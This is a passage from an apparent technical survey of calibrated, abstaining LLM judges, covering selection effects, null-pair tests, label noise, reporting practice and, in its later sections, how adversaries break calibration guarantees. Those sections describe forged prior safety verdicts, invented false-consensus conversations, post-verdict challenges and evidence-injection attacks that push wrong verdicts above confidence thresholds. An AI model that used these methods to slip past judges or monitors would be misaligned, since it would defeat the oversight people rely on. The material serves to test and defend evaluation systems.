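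Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and independent of each other, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged output to 71% with five. This makes a reported success more likely to be real only if the victim can be made to give a harmful answer to that request. Otherwise, all five flagged outputs are false alarms.

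### Why a guarantee for single cases does not carry over

The guarantees in earlier sections apply to new cases drawn the same way as the calibration cases. Outputs that a researcher picks because the judge accepted them are drawn differently, and the judge's error rate on them can be much higher.

Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests to a model 50 times each. The model gives harmful answers to 10 of the requests every time and never gives them to the other 90. An abstaining judge confidently flags all 500 harmful outputs and 45 (1%) of the 4,500 harmless ones. Of its 545 accepted "harmful" verdicts, 8.3% are wrong, so it meets a 10% error target even when only these verdicts count.

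The researcher then reports one flagged output for each request that has any. The 10 vulnerable requests give 10 real successes. If false alarms are independent, each of the other 90 requests has a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which adds about 36 false successes. The reported attack success rate is therefore about 46%, while the true rate is 10%. Of the selected outputs, 78% are harmless. No one has attacked the judge, and its error rate on single outputs is exactly as calibrated. The selection gives a request with one false alarm the same weight as a request with 50 harmful answers.

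A stricter threshold helps if it lowers the rate of confident false alarms, but that rate has to be below about 0.1% to keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 50 independent tries. Showing this with the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.10 requires about 2,250 harmless calibration outputs with no confident false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers to check a judge again when its scores select the outputs. With an abstaining judge, the user can do this by treating each request, with all its tries, as one case. The user runs all 50 tries on each calibration request, selects an output by the same rule as in the test, and has people label it. If the requests are independent, the exact binomial bound then applies to the selected outputs. As before, a 10% target needs at least 22 accepted cases without a mistake, but each case now takes 50 outputs. The judge in the example would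 fail this check because most of its selected outputs are harmless. The guarantee holds only for the number of tries, the attack and the victim used in calibration.

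## Null pairs and label audits: checking what the judge responds to

Every guarantee described so far limits how often a judge disagrees with its reference labels, so it is only as good as those labels and the cases they belong to. A judge that favours longer answers will do well on a benchmark where the longer answer is usually labelled as better. To find out what a judge responds to, researchers build test items whose correct verdict is known from how they were built. Some are pairs of answers with no real difference, and others are small edits that either change what a text claims or keep its claims the same.

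### Pairs with no better answer

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges pairs in which neither answer was better and counted how often they still named a winner. (Dark current is the current that flows in a light sensor in complete darkness.) The researchers wrote ten tasks with five requirements each. Each of the 60 null pairs consisted of two answers that met the same requirements in different words. Judges saw every pair in both orders and could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

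Suppose the judge sees answers P and Q with P first, and chooses P. Its verdict in the reverse order shows what kind of preference this was:

| P shown first | Q shown first | What the judge followed |
|---|---|---|
| First answer (P) | Second answer (P) | The same text both times: a stable content preference |
| First answer (P) | First answer (Q) | The same slot both times: a slot preference |
| First answer (P) | Tie | A preference in one order only |

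With P first alone, the three cases look identical. The researchers therefore translate each verdict from a slot back to a text before comparing the two orders. The share of all verdicts that name a winner is then

$$\text{stable} + \text{slot} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{one order only},$$

where each term is a share of pairs. The last term counts half because only one of its two verdicts names a winner.

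| Judge | Verdicts naming a winner | Stable content preference | Slot preference | One order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 45% | 53% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0% | 8% | 35% | 57% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B named a winner almost every time. Llama nearly always chose by slot, while Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same text in both orders in almost half the pairs. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as SCOPE does, should cancel most slot preferences and lead to abstention, but it would not remove stable preferences for one text.

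Identical answers are a much easier test than reworded ones. Qwen2.5-14B never named a winner between two copies of the same text, so a developer who tried only copies would have missed its behaviour on reworded answers. Llama named a winner in 67% of the calls with empty, blank or identical answers, but in none of the 40 calls with identical text.

The two texts in a null pair are equal only according to the checklist. Usami and colleagues collected no human judgments of the pairs, and a reader might have a good reason to prefer one wording. A stable preference is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the judge than a slot preference, which cannot reflect the quality of either text.

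### What an abstention rule should do with null pairs

Null pairs have no true winner, so a sound abstention rule should decline to name one on nearly all of them. If the judge can return a tie, that is also a correct verdict. The user can test this by running null pairs through the finished rule, including its threshold, and counting the winners it accepts. If it accepts none in 102 independent pairs, the true rate of accepted winners on null pairs is below 2.9% with 95% confidence.

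The calibration guarantee does not replace this test, because many calibration sets contain no ties. SCOPE's experiments, for example, excluded them. Suppose a rule calibrated without ties is applied to 1,000 pairs, 200 of which are ties. Among the other 800, it accepts 500 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong, a 10% error rate. If it also accepts verdicts that name a winner in 90 of the ties, 140 of its 590 accepted verdicts are wrong, or about 24%.

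An instruction that stops a judge from naming winners on null pairs can also make it miss real differences. When told to call a tie unless the difference was one of substance, Qwen2.5-32B stopped naming winners on null pairs, but it also found the better answer in only 50% of calls where the answers differed by one requirement, down from 94%. The lost verdicts all became ties rather than wrong choices, and the judge still caught every difference of five requirements. The paper's first version concluded that instructions change when a judge commits to a winner, not how small a difference it can detect. The revision withdraws the claim that the judge lost none of this ability. Two settings of one judge are too few to settle whether it did.

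The revision also tested two judges on 102 answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2, pairing each answer once with a copy of itself and once with a worse answer. Neither judge named a winner in more than 2 of the 102 copied pairs, but with the stricter instruction, both fell short of the researchers' requirement for finding the better answer. A judge that always calls a tie would pass any null-pair test, so passing means little unless the judge also passes a test that requires it to notice a difference.

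### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both properties with small edits to scientific claims. The judge grades whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. Changing the word order should leave the verdict alone. Replacing "one river basin" with "all river basins", or deleting "may", should change it. If J(x) is the verdict on claim x and T an edit, the two rates are

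$$S = P\big(J(Tx) = J(x)\big) \text{ for neutral edits}, \qquad R = P\big(J(Tx) \ne J(x)\big) \text{ for meaning-changing edits}.$$

Neither rate limits the other, since a judge that gives every claim the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Most robustness tests, including the attacks in Know Thy Judge that leave the correct label unchanged, check only whether the verdict stays the same.

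Language models wrote and screened the edits, but three human annotators decided whether each one made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed. A majority of the annotators confirmed 246 of 288 meaning-changing edits. Only 96 of 190 neutral edits were kept, because the annotators could not agree on those that added padding or detail. Some of the padding was not neutral, since a phrase such as "as is well known" asserts something that the evidence may not support.

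The researchers then set a cut-off on each judge's grades so that at least 90% of its verdicts survived the neutral edits:

| Judge | Verdict unchanged by neutral edits (S) | Verdict changed by meaning-changing edits (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 91% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 25% |
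| GLM-4.7-Flash | 98% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 9% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Llama 4 Scout missed nine in ten changes of meaning, though it would look like one of the best judges in a test of stability. The ranking by R is only approximate because S differs between judges. GLM-4.7-Flash had only two usable cut-offs, so some of its insensitivity may come from coarse grading. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and larger ones may detect more changes of meaning.

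The judges caught 38% of the changes that made a claim cover more cases and 26% of those that made it sound more certain. They caught only 21% of deleted hedges such as "may". Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate reduces one of these two kinds of overclaiming and increases the other, but they write in the body of the paper that they did not measure this.

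The paper does not report whether the judge's confidence falls when it misses a change. This matters for an abstaining judge because, if confidence does fall, the threshold can catch some of the misses.

### What surface features reveal about the labels

The same paper audits the labels of public benchmarks. The researchers trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting and similar surface features, then tested how often these picked the answer with the better label. Chance is 50%. The predictors were right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. (The abstract gives this range for five benchmarks, but the fifth has no pairs and the researchers could only test it one answer at a time.)

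On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. In a dataset whose labels came from the way each answer was generated, the surface predictors reached 99.6% accuracy. A developer could learn almost nothing about whether a judge understands the answers from its agreement with those labels.

Without abstaining, the four judges in SCOPE's main experiment were right on 73% to 78% of MT-Bench pairs, only 6 to 11 points above the surface predictor. This comparison is rough, because the two papers used different selections of pairs and the predictor, unlike the judges, learned from the benchmark's labels. A label that surface features predict can also be correct. For example, people may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. But a guarantee calibrated on MT-Bench cannot show whether a judge is responding to that information or just to the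 length.

RM-Bench was the hardest to predict because it presents each pair in several styles. That design is worth copying in a calibration set. An easier check is to run a surface predictor on the labelled cases and report its accuracy next to the judge's.

### How wrong labels reach the threshold

Even if nobody could guess the labels from surface features, some would be wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, the judge's true accepted error rate is e, and a share w of the labels is wrong, independently of the judge's mistakes. A verdict disagrees with its label when exactly one of them is wrong, so

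$$\text{measured error rate} = e(1-w) + (1-e)w.$$

If the true error rate e is 10% and a share w = 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 9.5% + 4.5% = 14%. The judge meets a 10% target but appears to miss it. For the measured rate to be 10%, the true rate would have to be about 5.6%, so the threshold rises and coverage falls. This is why flipping 5% of the labels cut coverage so sharply in SCOPE's experiments.

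With the exact binomial bound, even a perfect judge can fail if some calibration labels are wrong. At α = δ = 0.10, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration verdicts passes only if at most five of them disagree with the labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would show five apparent errors on average and pass only 62% of the time.

Wrong labels that agree with the judge's mistakes instead lower the measured error rate. Suppose the judge is again wrong on 10% of accepted cases, and the annotators made the same mistake on half of these. The label error rate is still 5%, but the measured error rate is now 5%. If shared mistakes still made up 5% of accepted cases at a lower threshold, a user with a 10% target could get a true error rate of 15%.

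To correct the threshold, the user therefore needs to know both the share of wrong labels and whether the labels and the judge tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Shared mistakes look like correct verdicts, so the user has to recheck a random sample of the cases where the judge and the labels agree, as well as cases where they disagree.

### What a report on a judge should state

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research organization RAND that can generate many of these tests. It reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens answers, and repeats some unchanged. It also rewrites answers so that the correct label flips, which tests whether a judge notices a change. That idea is therefore not quite as new as Chen and colleagues suggest, though their edits are much smaller and they report both rates together.

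Dev and colleagues tested four judges and found none reliable on all four benchmarks, but each test had only 10 to 16 items. When they edited records of AI agents' actions so that the agent broke a rule, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of 16 correctly and the other three judges got 14 each. The 95% interval for 11 out of 16 runs from 41% to 89%, so the test is too small to rank the judges. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before the test, which shows that automatic edits need review.

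The harness compares each verdict with an expected label, not with the judge's verdict on the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of paraphrased student essays. Paraphrasing may have changed its scores, or its scores may have differed from the expected ones even before the edit. A report should give the verdicts before and after the edit.

A reliability coefficient can also mislead, because it reflects the test material at least as much as the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of ten points. The KR-20 coefficient, which psychologists use to measure how consistently the items of a test rank people, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts. It was 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a judge that never erred would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's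 error rate held at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, measured against correct labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) adds a list of technical details to report, such as how the software reads the judge's output. The table gives some of the evidence for such requirements.

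| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Errors in each direction | Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained |
| Unreadable outputs | Zhu's judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of readable cases, but on 79.5% of all cases if unreadable ones count as errors |
| Exact instructions and output format | In a test by Usami and colleagues, the software could not read 188 of 306 verdicts with one instruction, but only 23 of 306 with another |
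| Other text the judge sees | Adding an irrelevant third program cut Qwen3.8's correct ties between equivalent programs from 100% to 86% in a test by Usami and colleagues |
| Verdicts that change with answer order | MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the answers |
| How far the votes in a panel share errors | Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B were right on 48.2% of cases, compared with 46.3% for one vote |

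For an abstaining judge, the report should also name the guarantee and give α, the coverage, the number of accepted calibration cases, and δ if the guarantee has one. Unreadable outputs reduce coverage just as abstentions do, so the report should count the two separately.

### Replacing the judge model

A new judge model needs a new threshold, even if it is more accurate than the old one. Suppose the old judge is wrong on 25% of cases, and a threshold of 0.90 accepts 40% of its verdicts, of which 8% are wrong. Its replacement is wrong on only 20% of cases but gives every verdict a confidence above 0.90. With the old threshold, the system accepts every verdict from the new judge, and the error rate among accepted verdicts rises from 8% to 20%.

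Comparing accuracy would not reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models on three sets of paired answers and found no significant change in accuracy. Releases with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes or express different levels of confidence. Larger models were not reliably better either. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain, and only on two of the three sets.

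Usami and colleagues treat any change to the model, the instructions or the software that reads the output as a new judge, and do not carry test results over from one judge to another. Recalibrating the threshold for each new judge also makes sense, and usually needs no new labels if the old labelled cases are still typical. The user runs the new judge on those cases and chooses the threshold from its verdicts and confidence scores. A user who tries several replacements and keeps the best should calibrate the final choice on fresh labelled cases.

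The provider of a hosted model may also change it without notice. A user can detect this by regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases, including null pairs, and comparing the verdicts and confidence scores with the stored ones. If the results shift by more than the judge's normal variation, the user has reason to stop accepting verdicts until they have recalibrated. Seeing no shift is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because it may have changed only on cases unlike those in the set.

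## How an adversary breaks a valid guarantee

A threshold can meet its target on clean cases and miss it badly once someone changes the text the model reads with each case. The clearest measurement comes from question answering. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on questions the models answered alone, then asked the same questions again after showing them false opinions from others.

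### The same question with a different score

Hu and Su used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The main tests used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For each question, conformal prediction keeps every answer that the model gives at least a certain probability. Hu and Su set this cut-off so that the kept answers would include the right one for 90% of questions.

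The models then saw each question with an invented conversation in which six other models gave their answers. The table shows how often the set still contained the right answer.

| What the six others answered | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed answers | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All gave the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

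Hu and Su illustrate the failure with invented numbers. Suppose the probability cut-off for including an answer in the set is 0.42, and the model, answering alone, gives the right answer a probability of 0.55. After the conversation, it gives the right answer 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

The attack lowers the success rate much more on some questions than on average. When Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor, its success rate fell from 90% to 76% overall, but from 87% to 47% on the tenth of questions where the right answer had only just cleared the cut-off. An attacker can find vulnerable questions by querying the system first. When the attack targeted only the tenth of questions with the lowest reported confidence, the predictor's success rate on them fell from 92% to 52%. The overall rate fell only from 90% to 86%,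 so someone monitoring the average would see little wrong. Choosing these questions required no answer key, but inventing the conversations did, because the six models had to agree on a wrong answer.

In one experiment, the system works much like an abstaining judge. It acts on its answer if the set contains exactly one, and otherwise passes the question to a human. Without the conversation, it acted on 44.6% of questions. With six wrong opinions, it acted on only 9.2%, so the rule did respond to the attack. But when the opinions changed the system's preferred answer from right to wrong, it acted on a wrong answer 12.1% of the time. Each test set had about 150 questions and about 64 such changes, so roughly 8 of the 14 answers that the system acted on were wrong because of the attack.

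Gemma-2-9B acted on the wrong answer in 0.2% of such changes, Qwen2.5-7B in 28.7%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 71.4%. Qwen2.5-32B was the largest model in this test and the most confident when it answered alone.

Hu and Su did not test LLM judges, which they mention only as a newer use of conformal methods that also assumes clean calibration data. Their result probably extends to judges, since a pairwise verdict is a multiple-choice question with two answers, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

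*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from tests of JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV passed 24% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged once they included a forged verdict from a supposed earlier safety check. The same kind of forgery never worked when JEV screened harmful requests. Like the invented conversations, the forgery gives the judge somebody else's false conclusion and leaves the original material unchanged.

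### Why reweighting cannot repair it

Weighted conformal prediction is a standard repair for calibration cases that differ from future ones. It gives each calibration case x the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{future}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}.$$

If hard questions are twice as common in deployment as in the calibration set, each hard calibration question gets twice the weight. This works when the mix of questions changes but the model still behaves the same way on each question.

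In Hu and Su's experiment, the mix of questions stays the same, but the model treats them differently. Every weight is therefore 1, so the weighted threshold equals the old one. Knowing which questions the attacker will choose would not help either, because the weight depends only on the question, and the same question can appear with or without an attack.

Reweighting the clean calibration set cannot correct for the attack, even if the conversation counts as part of the input, so that attacked inputs differ from clean ones. The set contains no conversations like those in the attacked inputs, so there are no cases for the user to give more weight. This is true even if the attacker never adapts. Hu and Su also argue that the attacker can change the conversation after seeing how the user has estimated the weights, so there is no fixed future distribution to estimate.

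Calibrating each model separately did not solve the problem. At the 90% target, the success rate under attack was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B. Only Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. A 99% target held under attack, but only because the sets contained almost every answer.

### Challenging a judge after its verdict

An adversary may also be able to argue with the judge. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. After each judge chose the better answer, the researchers repeated the question, asked neutrally for a second look, or challenged the verdict. The challenges were expressions of doubt, claims that experts disagreed, or reasons for preferring one of the answers.

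Without a challenge, the judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when they saw the same prompt again and none of 200 after the neutral request. They reversed 49% of their verdicts when the challenge favoured the answer they had rejected, and 74% when it appealed to experts.

A second test chose the favoured answer without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported the verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of verdicts overall and 31.7% after an appeal to experts, but the share of verdicts for the favoured answer fell only slightly, from 51.3% to 49.4%. These overall figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and 21% of those it supported.

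This is hard to reconcile with the first test, where challenges opposing the verdict reversed it 49% of the time. Dutta and Moharir treat the two tests as complementary and do not explain the discrepancy. The evidence that challenges can change these judges' verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence that an adversary can steer the judges to a chosen answer.

In the first test, 64% of the reversals with a human label moved away from the answer people preferred, mostly because 68% of the original verdicts were right. The judges reversed wrong verdicts slightly more often than right ones (54% versus 45%). Appeals to experts lowered agreement with the human labels from 67% to 48%.

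The judges gave every verdict a confidence between 70 and 100, and the average fell only from 89 to 82 after a challenge. Dutta and Moharir conclude that confidence cannot identify unreliable verdicts. Their figures do not quite establish this, because verdicts can still be ranked by confidence within that range. Confidence fell in 81% of the reversals, so a threshold high in the range might exclude many of them.

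A user can avoid this attack by recording the first verdict and not letting the judged party reply. This does not prevent attacks that use forged opinions or altered answers, because those reach the judge before it gives any verdict.

### The arithmetic of a few hostile inputs

The damage to a guarantee depends on how many hostile inputs the judge accepts. In the worst case, a share π of all inputs is hostile, and the judge accepts every one of them and gets it wrong. Let c be the judge's coverage on honest inputs and r its accepted error rate on them. The accepted error rate over all inputs is then

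$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,c\,r + \pi}{(1-\pi)\,c + \pi}.$$

The numerator counts wrong accepted verdicts and the denominator counts all accepted verdicts, both as shares of all inputs. Suppose π = 0.05, c = 0.5 and r = 0.10. Out of 1,000 inputs, 50 are hostile, and the judge accepts a wrong verdict on each. It also accepts verdicts on 475 of the 950 honest inputs, of which 47.5 are wrong on average. The user therefore sees an error rate of 97.5/525, or 18.6%, even though the judge still meets its 10% target on honest inputs.

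Abstention makes this worse because the judge abstains only on honest inputs, so hostile inputs make up 5% of what arrives but 9.5% of what the judge accepts. The table shows how the hostile share of accepted inputs grows as coverage falls, with π still at 0.05.

| Coverage on honest inputs | Hostile share of accepted verdicts | Accepted error rate if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 14.5% |
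| 50% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| 25% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 41.0% |

A stricter threshold usually also lowers r, but the accepted error rate cannot fall below the hostile share in the middle column. If the user raises the threshold until coverage is 25% and the error rate on honest inputs is only 2%, the accepted error rate rises from 18.6% to 19.0%.

A safety margin helps if hostile inputs are rare. A user who wants at most 10% errors can calibrate to 5% on honest inputs. At 50% coverage, the accepted error rate then stays within 10% if at most 2.7% of inputs are hostile. With no margin, the accepted error rate on honest inputs is already 10%, so one hostile input in a thousand is enough to exceed the target.

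### When abstention still helps

Real judges will decline some hostile inputs. Let a be the share of hostile inputs that the judge accepts, and m the share of those accepted verdicts that are wrong. The formula becomes

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,c\,r + \pi\,a\,m}{(1-\pi)\,c + \pi\,a}.$$

For a given π, the share of accepted verdicts that come from hostile inputs depends on the ratio of a to c. If a stricter threshold halves both, that share stays the same. Abstention reduces it only if hostile inputs tend to receive lower confidence than honest ones. With π = 0.05, c = 0.5, r = 0.10 and m = 1, the accepted error rate is 10.9% if the judge accepts a tenth of the hostile inputs, compared with 18.6% if it accepts all of them.

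Hu and Su's combined system did well by this measure, because it acted on 44.6% of clean questions and only 9.2% of attacked ones. If 5% of questions came with false opinions, those questions would make up about 1% of the ones it acted on. Qwen2.5-32B would offer much less protection, since it usually stayed confident after switching to the wrong answer.

The evidence for judges is mixed. Li and colleagues assumed that JEV's user sends a human every verdict with a confidence below 0.7. Without an attack, JEV flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. The most effective attack on this task made it more lenient on 19 of them, and 7 of those passed. All 7 verdicts had a confidence below 0.7, so a human would have reviewed them.

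This is encouraging but rests on seven cases. If a third of successful attacks produced confident verdicts, a sample of seven would still contain none about 6% of the time. The check also left out phishing detection, where the most effective forgery got 29% of the flagged emails past JEV.

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models that choose from fixed answers, including two versions of JEV, on tasks such as routing complaints and classifying security findings. The attacker could only add text to the evidence and see the probabilities the model returned. On cases the model had first got right, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 32% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model. A confidence threshold did not reliably screen out these wrong answers.

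In one example, two versions of JEV dismissed a real leaked credential as a test value, with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.90 would have sent both cases to a human, but a threshold of 0.75 would have accepted both mistakes. The attack stopped as soon as it had confirmed the wrong answer, but an attacker who knew the threshold could have continued and tried to raise the confidence above it.

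Stated confidence may be even easier to manipulate. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that adding phrases to the prompt about how to express confidence can greatly change the confidence a model states. The attacks also widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. The tests used models that were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge that relies on stated confidence could have the same weakness.

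### A test for abstaining judges

To find out whether a guarantee survives an attack, a researcher would have to measure the accepted verdicts on attacked inputs. The test could work as follows:

1. Calibrate the judge on clean cases, then fix its threshold, instructions and model version.
2. Measure its coverage and accepted error rate on new clean cases.
3. Give an adversary another set of labelled cases and a fixed number of queries for each. This adversary does not know the threshold and looks only for a wrong verdict.
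4. Repeat the attack with an adversary who knows the threshold and continues until the wrong verdict has enough confidence to pass it.
5. Have people label the altered inputs again where the alteration could have changed the right answer, then report coverage and the accepted error rate for each adversary.

Both adversaries should get the same number of queries, or the comparison can't separate the effect of what they know from the effect of how many queries they make. The researcher should count each case once, using the final input the adversary submits, because the search may involve dozens of attempts. A separate test could let the adversary select from many unaltered outputs, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that this accumulates the judge's false positives.

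The results then go into the formula. In an invented example, the judge accepts 50% of clean inputs and gets 8% of those wrong. Against the adversary who does not know the threshold, it accepts 30% of attacked inputs and gets 70% of those wrong. Against the adversary who knows it, the judge accepts 60% and gets 95% of those wrong. If 5% of all inputs are attacked, the overall error rate among accepted inputs is 9.9% with the first adversary and 13.2% with the second, so the judge meets a 10% target only if the threshold stays secret.

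Hiding the judge's probabilities from an attacker may not help much. Li and colleagues compared an attacker who saw the probabilities with one who saw only the resulting decision, allowing each eight queries per request. Against JEV, the attacker who saw the probabilities succeeded on 5 of 50 requests, and the one who saw only the decision succeeded on 4. Against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they succeeded on 11 and 14, respectively. These samples are small, and the attacker did need fewer queries when the probabilities were visible.

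Results should include coverage because an attacker may want to overload the human reviewers rather than get a wrong verdict accepted. When Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmless requests to defend the requests' wording, the share that three judges from the GLM family declined to pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. Every accepted verdict could still be right in such an attack, but the extra reviews would take reviewers' time away from real problems.

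No published study appears to have run this whole test on an abstaining judge with a calibrated guarantee. *Same Attack, Different Judge* and *JevBreak* come closest, since both examine a judge's confidence after an attack. But Li and colleagues tested one judge with a fixed cut-off of 0.7, not one calibrated to an error target. Birur and colleagues measured how often an attack turns one confident answer into another, but their attacker did not aim for a particular threshold. The developers of the guarantees have not prioritized this either. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* lists subjective evaluation and judges without visible probabilities as future work, but not hostile inputs.

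### Calibrating on attacked examples

One defense is to put attacked examples in the calibration set. The theorem still applies, but the guarantee then covers only that mix of clean and attacked inputs.

Suppose 5% of the calibration cases are attacked. At the chosen threshold, the judge accepts 40% of the honest cases, with a 3% error rate. It also accepts half of the attacked cases and gets all of those wrong. The error rate among accepted cases is 9.0%, which meets a 10% target. If attacks later double to 10% of inputs, the error rate rises to 14.8%. If attacks stay at 5% of inputs but a new attack gets 90% of its inputs accepted, the error rate rises to 13.3%.

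The user can make the guarantee hold for any mix of honest cases and known kinds of attack by requiring the threshold to meet the error target on each of them separately. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the separate rates, so it also meets the target. But if an attack makes every accepted verdict wrong, the judge has to decline all inputs from that attack. The separate requirements also offer no guarantee against a new kind of attack.

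Calibrating on attacks can also greatly reduce coverage. When Hu and Su calibrated their combined system on questions with false opinions, its sets again contained the right answer 90% of the time. In cases where the opinions had changed its preferred answer, the system acted on the wrong answer only 2.6% of the time, down from 12.1%. But the new threshold reduced these errors mainly by sending almost every question to a human. The system acted on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% for the original system without an attack.

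A defender can make this repair without knowing which questions the attacker will choose, either by applying the cautious threshold to every question or by calibrating on a mixture of clean and attacked ones. Hu and Su suggest the mixture for future work, but argue that the repair is usually unavailable because the defender would need to know the attacker's choice of questions in advance. The harder problem is that the attacker acts after the defender has calibrated, and can choose an attack that the calibration set does not contain.

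In Birur and colleagues' tests, fixed attack texts produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 6% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model. Texts adapted to each case and model succeeded three to eight times as often. A threshold calibrated on the fixed texts could therefore be far too lenient against an attacker who adapts.

Attacks collected from another system can be just as misleading, because they can understate how vulnerable the tested system is. Birur and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna through two interfaces, one that returns probabilities for fixed answers and one for ordinary chat. Attack texts found through the probability interface worked in only 28.0% of attempts through the chat interface, but a new search through the chat interface succeeded in 76.5%.

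A system can still resist attacks that its calibration set did not contain. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets error budgets for the tool calls of AI agents, tested the successful attacks from unfamiliar families that were hardest to detect. A single fixed threshold had a violation rate of 3.6% to 6.5%, against a limit of 2%, while separate thresholds for each field of a tool call kept the rate at 0.0%. However, the calibration guarantee does not cover the next unfamiliar attack. Methods designed for changing inputs try to replace the assumption of a fixed mix with a weaker one.

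## Guarantees designed for shifting or hostile inputs

For a guarantee to hold when the inputs change, another assumption must replace exchangeability. Reweighting assumes that the mix of cases changes but each kind of case stays as hard to judge as before. Certifying each set of conditions separately requires labelled cases from each set. Online learning assumes very little about the inputs but needs feedback on every answer. An evidence check limits which answers the judge can choose but doesn't bound the error rate.

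### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction works under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, but fails against Hu and Su's false opinions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the covariate-shift result for a user who knows the weight w(x) of every input.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives the n calibration cases and the new case equal weight. The weighted version gives case i the weight

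$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_{\text{new}})}.$$

For each possible answer, the user adds up the weight of the new case and the weights of the calibration cases whose correct answers fit at least as badly as that answer does. The set includes the answer if the total is above α. With the right weights, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets.

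Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after one. Intervals using known weights contained it 90.8% of the time after the shift, but the results varied more between splits because cases with large weights dominate. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of calibration cases as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight.

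A high-probability guarantee is more demanding, and *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gets one by running the weighted method at a stricter level. In one of its examples, a rare kind of input becomes about 21 times as common and the rest barely changes. Under a bound based on the largest weight, 500 calibration cases then count as only about 24, although by the rule of thumb they still count as more than 400.

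*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a similar weighting works for label shift, which is a change in how common each correct answer is. For example, a larger share of outputs might be harmful, while harmful outputs look the same as before.

### When the proportions are uncertain

Users rarely know the weights. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) estimates them for a judge whose traffic falls into known groups, such as types of task. A group's weight is its share of current traffic divided by its share during calibration. The method counts the items in each group in two unlabelled samples and computes an exact binomial interval for each share. It then keeps every label that would be in the prediction set under at least one choice of weights the intervals allow.

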